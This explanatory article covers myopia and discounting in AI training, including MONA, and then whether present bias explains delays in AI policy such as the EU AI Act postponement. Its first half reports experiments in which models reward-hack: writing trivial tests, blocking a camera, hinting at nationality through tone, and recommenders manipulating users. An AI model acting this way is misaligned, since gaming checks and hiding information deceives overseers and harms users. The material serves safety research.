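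A trained agent may also plan further ahead than the time horizon used in its training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training with gamma = 0 stops later rewards from reinforcing long-term plans, but it doesn't remove planning that the model learned in some other way.

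The discount rate k that researchers estimate from a language model's choices about money does not reveal the gamma used in training either.

### The case for and against myopic agents

The safety argument for myopia is that many harmful strategies take time to pay off. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues pointed out that an agent rewarded only for the present step has no incentive to carry out long-term plans, or to accept a loss now for a later gain. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI argued that gaining power and using it both take time, so an agent with short-term goals has less reason to seek it.

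Myopia could also make supervision simpler. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that works out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then takes that action in the real one. If the altered model covers only a short period, the agent never starts a plan whose reward comes after that period ends.

The main drawback of a short time horizon is that a person has to look ahead for the agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of a person who teaches an agent to do a backflip by rewarding each movement that contributes to it. The person doesn't need to be able to do a backflip, but must recognize which movements help and watch for harmful long-term effects. This limits the agent to strategies that people can recognize in advance as useful. A short horizon also conflicts with the demand for agents that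 finish long tasks on their own, and Farquhar and colleagues observe that developers are training AI systems over longer horizons.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, a recommender loses 100 points when it first shows conspiracy theories to a user who dislikes them. The user then becomes a believer, and each further recommendation earns 100 points. The total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a recommender with a very short horizon would not show the user conspiracy theories.

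Clickbait earns a click immediately but loses the user's trust later, so a one-step recommender chooses it and one with a longer horizon avoids it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing the user is worthwhile for the recommender at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not at shorter or longer ones. Designers who change the horizon to prevent one kind of manipulation may therefore encourage another.

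### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to keep the safety benefit of myopia while giving up less capability. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, using several actions that only work in combination.

Training with MONA goes through these steps for each action:

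1. The agent acts.
2. An overseer, which can be a person or another AI model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing how the task turns out.
3. The algorithm adds this approval to any immediate reward.
4. The algorithm updates the agent using that sum alone, as if the task had ended there.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the present reward plus discounted future rewards, whereas MONA maximizes the present reward plus an overseer's approval. Only the approval accounts for later consequences, so an agent gains nothing by preparing a trick for later unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the overseer's estimates of those consequences were ideal. If the estimates instead reflect how well a particular expert would do from that point on, the agent does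 at least as well as the expert.

Their first experiment used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored each test for validity and correctness, but not for whether the set of tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended mainly on the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

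With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing tests also reinforced the earlier choice of tests, so the model could get more reward by writing easy ones. After about 500 training steps, it was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's code called Python's sorting function.

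Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, so the difference came from whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions. MONA would not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected test answers.

The second experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one of the two boxes and then push both in, which earns almost 2 points. The designers' measure, which is hidden from the agent, subtracts a point for the second box, so the two boxes together score zero.

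Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon from one step, which is MONA, up to the full 50 steps. With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With less accurate approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons they still did so without blocking the camera. When blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps it takes to block the camera, which designers usually won't know in advance.

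MONA also requires that approval not depend on what happens later. In a third experiment, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and MONA did not. But the hints returned under MONA when the researchers set approval by having a fixed model finish the task and scoring its decision.

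Farquhar and colleagues use a small decision problem with two paths to show why MONA gives no guarantee. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91 points, the highest possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and ends with −91. The more myopic agent does better only by luck, because the path that looks best immediately is also best overall.

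A myopic agent could find a reward hack by accident in the same way, if the first move happened to earn its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that actively searches for hacks. This seems reasonable, but their language-model experiments had only two steps, so the results are weak evidence about agents that work for hours. In January 2025, they advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the systems of the time and proposed MONA for much more capable ones.

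### Long-run incentives in systems that look myopic

Setting gamma to 0 isn't enough to keep later outcomes out of training. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a game that an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. With gamma = 0, the agent should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes a round later and so doesn't count.

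A basic learning algorithm did defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated earlier tended to score better at each comparison, so the process copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although every learner still had a gamma of 0.

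Another common algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs without any such selection. Q-learning estimates the reward that follows each action. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. The algorithm wrongly credited the extra reward to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's cooperation benefited another. This worked less well when populations were small and comparisons were frequent, and learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate but changed users' interests faster. The simulation assumed that recommendations change users, so it shows how training can amplify this effect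 but not how large the effect is in real life.

Long-run metrics can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues discuss YouTube's 2016 recommender, which chose videos by predicting how long a user's session would last. Session length depends on everything the user watches after a recommendation, so the prediction covered later viewing even though the system looked myopic because it made each recommendation separately.

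Suppose a company repeatedly deploys such a recommender and retrains its predictions on the resulting sessions. In each round, the system learns what its current recommendations lead to, and the next version uses this to choose better ones. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the same behavior as full long-horizon reinforcement learning. Real recommenders may not get that far, because predictions are imperfect, users change for other reasons, and companies filter the results.

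MONA failed for the same reason when a fixed model finished the loan task. The approval looked like a one-step reward, but it contained information about the outcome. An auditor who wants to know the time horizon of a system's training should therefore check gamma, but also what the system's metrics measure and how developers choose between versions.

### Changing a model's patience after training

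In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, published in August 2026, Michal Mráz and Justin Shenk tried to shift the time preferences of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, without retraining it. They took 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer, and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed each answer. They subtracted the short-term average from the long-term average to get a vector. They added this vector to the activations to push the model toward long-term answers, or subtracted it to push the model toward short-term ones.

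To see whether this affected choices about money, they asked the model to choose between one sum now and another after a delay of one hour to ten years. They estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be for the model to be indifferent, and averaged this ratio across 12 delays. The results below are for the strongest push at layer 40 of 64.

| Change to the model | Later-to-sooner ratio at indifference | Chose the later sum |
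|---|---|---|
| Pushed toward short-term answers | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Pushed toward long-term answers | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The unaltered model needed about $267 later, on average, to give up $100 now. The figure of 8.34 is probably too low, because at the ten-year delay the model pushed toward the short term always took the money now, even when the later sum was 100 times larger, the most the researchers offered. Random vectors of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results.

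Mráz and Shenk also tested the vector on 180 travel-planning requests, scoring the model's itineraries by the share of commonsense checks they passed. A moderate push toward the long term improved the score, while pushes toward the short term lowered it. The strongest long-term push also lowered it, possibly because such a large change made the model's writing less coherent. Planning a trip requires keeping track of many constraints but not waiting for a reward, so a better score is only indirect evidence of a longer horizon.

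The vector may also represent more than time. In the training questions, long-term answers tended to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term answers more urgent and practical, so the vector could partly be changing the style of the answers. Its effect on choices about money suggests that it represents time preference at least in part.

Mráz and Shenk tested only one model, with step-by-step reasoning turned off, and did not check whether simply telling it to think long-term would work as well. Like most of the other tests of language models, their test always offered a sum now, so it cannot detect present bias.

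## Whether present bias explains short-sighted AI policy

Writers on AI risk often use discounting to explain why governments put off action on AI. They argue that safety measures cost money and slow development now, while the harms they prevent come later, and that people give too much weight to the present. In some versions of the argument, people discount distant dangers because they expect to die first, and election cycles and quarterly earnings reports make governments and companies similarly impatient.

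The argument is strongest when it explains why governments fail to carry out their plans, as well as why they neglect problems. Suppose a safety rule costs a government 60 in the year it takes effect and prevents a harm of 100 a year later. The government has a beta of 0.5, so it gives future costs and benefits half weight, and it doesn't discount in any other way. A year before the rule would take effect, the cost counts as 30 and the benefit as 50, so the government schedules the rule. When the year arrives, the cost counts as 60 and the benefit still as 50, so it postpones the rule by a year. It could do this every year, each time sincerely intending to adopt the rule the next year, much as Lamont and colleagues' hyperbolic agent kept putting off its large reward.

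This account has little scholarly support. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review about 20 biases that could affect AI developers and policymakers, but have no section on discounting or present bias. The closest biases they cover are scope neglect (responding much the same way to harms of very different sizes), the planning fallacy (underestimating how long work will take) and restraint bias (overrating one's own self-control). They also recommend that leading AI companies agree well in advance how they will respond if their systems reach dangerous capabilities. This is a commitment device, but they recommend it because people judge differences in scale better when a decision is still far off.

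### What would count as evidence

Evidence of present bias requires that the same actor plan to act later and then postpone as the date nears, without having learned anything new. Neglect of the future is not enough, because a steadily impatient or myopic government would also neglect the future, but it would never plan to act.

Researchers can test small groups for present bias. IGC (2024), an economics research center, describes an experiment in which health workers, individually and in groups, divided their effort between two days that were a week apart. They made the choice again on the first day, just before starting work. The researchers carried out one randomly selected decision, which gave the workers a reason to answer honestly. Nobody can run this experiment on a government, and the voters, the lawmakers and the facts may change between a government's two choices.

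### The EU's postponed rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or biometric identification, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. In 2026 EU lawmakers delayed the first set of duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2, 2028. Parliament approved the change on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first set was due to apply.

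The EU planned to act and then postponed just before the date, which looks like present bias, but lawmakers gave reasons that count as new information. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they explained that the technical standards companies need to comply were late and that member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Keeping the original date would therefore have significantly raised the cost of compliance. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), gives the aim as preventing legal uncertainty.

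The lateness of the standards and authorities does not settle whether present bias was involved, because that lateness itself needs explaining. Officials may have put off the work because it was unpleasant, which would be present bias at an earlier stage. They may also have misjudged how long it would take, which is the planning fallacy and requires no change of preference. The lawmakers were also not all the same people, since Europeans elected a new Parliament in June 2024, after the previous one had passed the Act.

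The EU's delay does not affect existing bans or the duties on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. So lawmakers postponed rules about harms that hiring software can do today, but kept the rules for the models that people most often link to future catastrophes. Long delays before harm cannot explain that choice. The regulation that introduced the delay also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. This ban fits a preference for acting on visible harms, but lawmakers could also defend it as a response to strong evidence.

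Some critics do not think the delay was short-sighted. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time" when it should have changed the rules. On that view, postponing a bad rule is better than enforcing it on time but worse than fixing it.

December 2027 will be a better test of present bias. If the standards and national authorities are ready by then and the same lawmakers postpone again, new information will be a much weaker explanation for the delay.

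### Why a laboratory discount rate does not carry over

Even if policymakers discount later harms, laboratory studies don't show by how much. The k of 0.013 per day for the controls in the heroin study was measured with small sums and delays of up to six months. Applying it to a harm 30 years away means extrapolating to a delay sixty times longer than any in the study.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis that found an average discount rate of about 33% a year across experiments, whereas economists typically use about 5% in models of whole economies. US regulators' rates are also lower than the experimental average. According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. The table shows what share of its weight a harm keeps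 at each rate.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Harm in 3 years | Harm in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in the heroin study | 0.013 a day, hyperbolic | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Average across experiments | 33% a year | 43% | 0.02% |
| US regulation, higher rate | 7% a year | 82% | 13% |
| Models of whole economies | 5% a year | 86% | 23% |
| US regulation, lower rate | 3% a year | 92% | 41% |

A government that used the first rate would give a harm one year away 17% of its full weight. It would have little reason to build a bridge or train a doctor, so the rate does not describe how governments make most decisions.

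Writers who blame hyperbolic discounting for the neglect of distant risks usually mean steep discounting. Hyperbolic discounting can give distant harms more weight than exponential discounting does. With a k of 0.05 per year, a harm 30 years away keeps 40% of its weight, compared with 23% under exponential discounting at 5% per year.

*Changing How We Discount to Make Public Policy More Responsive* (Axtell and McRae, 2006) argued that US agencies should switch to hyperbolic discounting because that is how people discount. But how people discount is not enough to show how an agency should. A hyperbolic agency that measured delays from the date of each review would also be prone to preference reversals, and could approve a long-term program one year and cancel it a few years later without any new reason.

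Recent forecasts suggest a much shorter delay before AI could cause serious harm. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If serious harms could follow within three years, discounting them at a constant 3% a year reduces their weight by only 8%, which is far too little to explain inaction. Present bias could still explain it, because beta reduces the weight of a harm next year by the same proportion as that of a harm in 30 years. Short timelines therefore weaken the claim that governments neglect AI risk because it is far away, but not the claim that they keep putting off the burden of reducing it.

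### Groups of consistent people

A government could also behave as if it were present-biased even if none of its members are. Suppose two voters each discount at a constant rate, one with a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, and the group acts on the average of their valuations.

| Choice | Value of 100 | Value of 125 a year later | Group prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 125 next year | 100 | 87.5 | 100 |
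| 100 in year 10 or 125 in year 11 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 125 |

The impatient voter always wants the 100, and the patient voter always wants the 125. When the choice is ten years away, the impatient voter cares so little about it that the patient voter effectively decides, and the group plans to take the 125. When year 10 arrives, the impatient voter cares fully about the choice, and the group takes the 100.

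Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this problem is general. If members discount at different rates, any collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences is inconsistent over time unless it follows one member's preferences. A ranking that adds up members' valuations, as in the example, is always present-biased.

The combined curve can be exactly hyperbolic. If the yearly discount factors δ in a large group range evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on a reward t years away is

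∫ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t)

which is a hyperbola with a k of 1 per year. Sozou's argument about uncertain risks averages exponentials too, but the person in it keeps to the plan. A group doesn't lose its impatient members as time passes, so it reverses.

*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) found the same pattern in people choosing for a group. Participants acted as "social planners", whose choices determined what other people with different discount factors received. Three quarters of the planners were present-biased, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. About a third seemed to care only about the group's total benefit, and the rest also cared about how equally it was shared.

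How far this applies to a parliament depends on how it decides. In a majority vote between the 100 and the 125, each consistent voter votes the same way every year, so the result never reverses. Reversals need a process that accounts for how strongly people care, such as bargaining over a budget. Majority voting has a different problem when there are many possible spending plans, because plan A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A.

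Group discounting is a plausible reason for governments to break plans. If it is the cause, teaching each lawmaker to be less impulsive would not help, because none of them is impulsive. The group would need a rule that is hard to undo. But nobody has measured how much lawmakers' discount rates differ on AI, so the result shows only that group discounting could lead governments to break plans.

### Other reasons to delay

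Elections are a simpler explanation. A politician who expects to leave office in four years gains little from preventing a harm ten years away, even if they are personally patient. They may also like rules that take effect after the next election, because they get the credit now and a successor faces the complaints. If the successor then postpones the rules, the government seems to have changed its preference, although neither politician has. IGC argues more generally that a group can become inconsistent when its members' influence shifts.

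Competition can have the same effect. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and countries racing to build advanced AI may cut corners, and that those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy it. A company in a race might care a great deal about the future and still refuse to slow down alone. One way to tell whether competition or present bias is the reason is to offer the company an agreement to slow down that starts immediately and binds its rivals too. A company worried only about losing the race should accept, while a present-biased one would still object to slowing down now. Concern about competitors also played some part in the EU's delay, which its supporters presented partly as a way to protect European competitiveness.

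People also disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a minister who thinks one is very unlikely will spend little on preventing it at any discount rate. Surveys of concern about AI are hard to interpret for a similar reason, since people who worry little about a future harm may doubt that it will happen. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which more than 10,000 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms.

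Worrying more about biased hiring software than about human extinction from AI isn't evidence of discounting, because the two harms differ in more than timing. Biased hiring software already exists, whereas extinction by AI is uncertain and would be a different kind of loss. Someone with no impatience could reasonably worry more about the harm they are sure of. To measure discounting, researchers would have to describe the same harm with the same probability and change only when it happens.

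In Growiec and Prettner's stranger explanation, taking extinction seriously makes people less willing to invest in the future. Their model has constant yearly risks of individual death, m, and human extinction, M. A selfish person multiplies the value of each further year by (1 − m)(1 − M). Someone who cares equally about their descendants, in a family of constant size, multiplies it by only (1 − M), because births make up for deaths. A higher M increases discounting in both cases, since nothing offsets extinction.

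Suppose each year of human survival is worth 1 and there is no other discounting. The expected value of the future is then 1/M, where M is the annual extinction risk. This is 100 when the risk is 1% and 50 when it is 2%. Halving the risk adds 100 in the first case but only 50 in the second. The more dangerous world gains less from the same proportional improvement because its expected future is shorter.

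This depends heavily on the risk staying constant forever. If the danger from AI lasts for one decade and then passes, removing one percentage point of risk is worth the same whether the starting risk is 2% or 20%. Growiec and Prettner also allow an exception when people believe that a measure will lower the extinction risk, as supporters of AI safety measures presumably do. Their paradox is more convincing for ordinary long-term investments, such as pensions, than for efforts to prevent extinction. Their model leaves out present bias, so it can explain why a society invests too little but not why it would abandon a plan.

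### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments would have reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes even at fairly high discount rates. Shulman and Thornley consider a package of US measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation goes as follows:

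1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
2. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if the whole benefit came at the end, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the case for the package doesn't depend on caring about distant generations. The benefits would exceed the costs at any constant discount rate up to about 12% a year. At 33%, the average rate found in laboratory studies, the benefit would shrink to about $73 billion, far less than the package would cost.

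The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment rather than a measurement. At a 7% discount rate, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, so the conclusion would hold if the estimate were moderately too high, but not if it were ten times too high. AI also accounts for only a small part of the package, up to $10 billion of its cost, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from that part. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, the US government spends less than its own discount rates would justify, so those rates can't explain the shortfall.

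CEPS, a Brussels think tank, raises a common objection to long-term reasoning in AI law in its commentary *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024). Longtermists hold that improving the far future should be a top priority. CEPS argues that they in effect set the discount rate at zero, which lets one remote scenario outweigh education, health and AI's benefits. It adds that discounting should also reflect the chance that a future harm never happens.

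The first point is a fair criticism of anyone who would accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny reduction in extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments could not adopt such a policy, so they use standard discount rates. On the second point, their estimate already includes the chance that no catastrophe happens, so raising the discount rate for that reason would count the same doubt twice. Someone who thinks the danger is unlikely should lower the probability instead, which keeps disagreement about AI separate from disagreement about how much the future matters.
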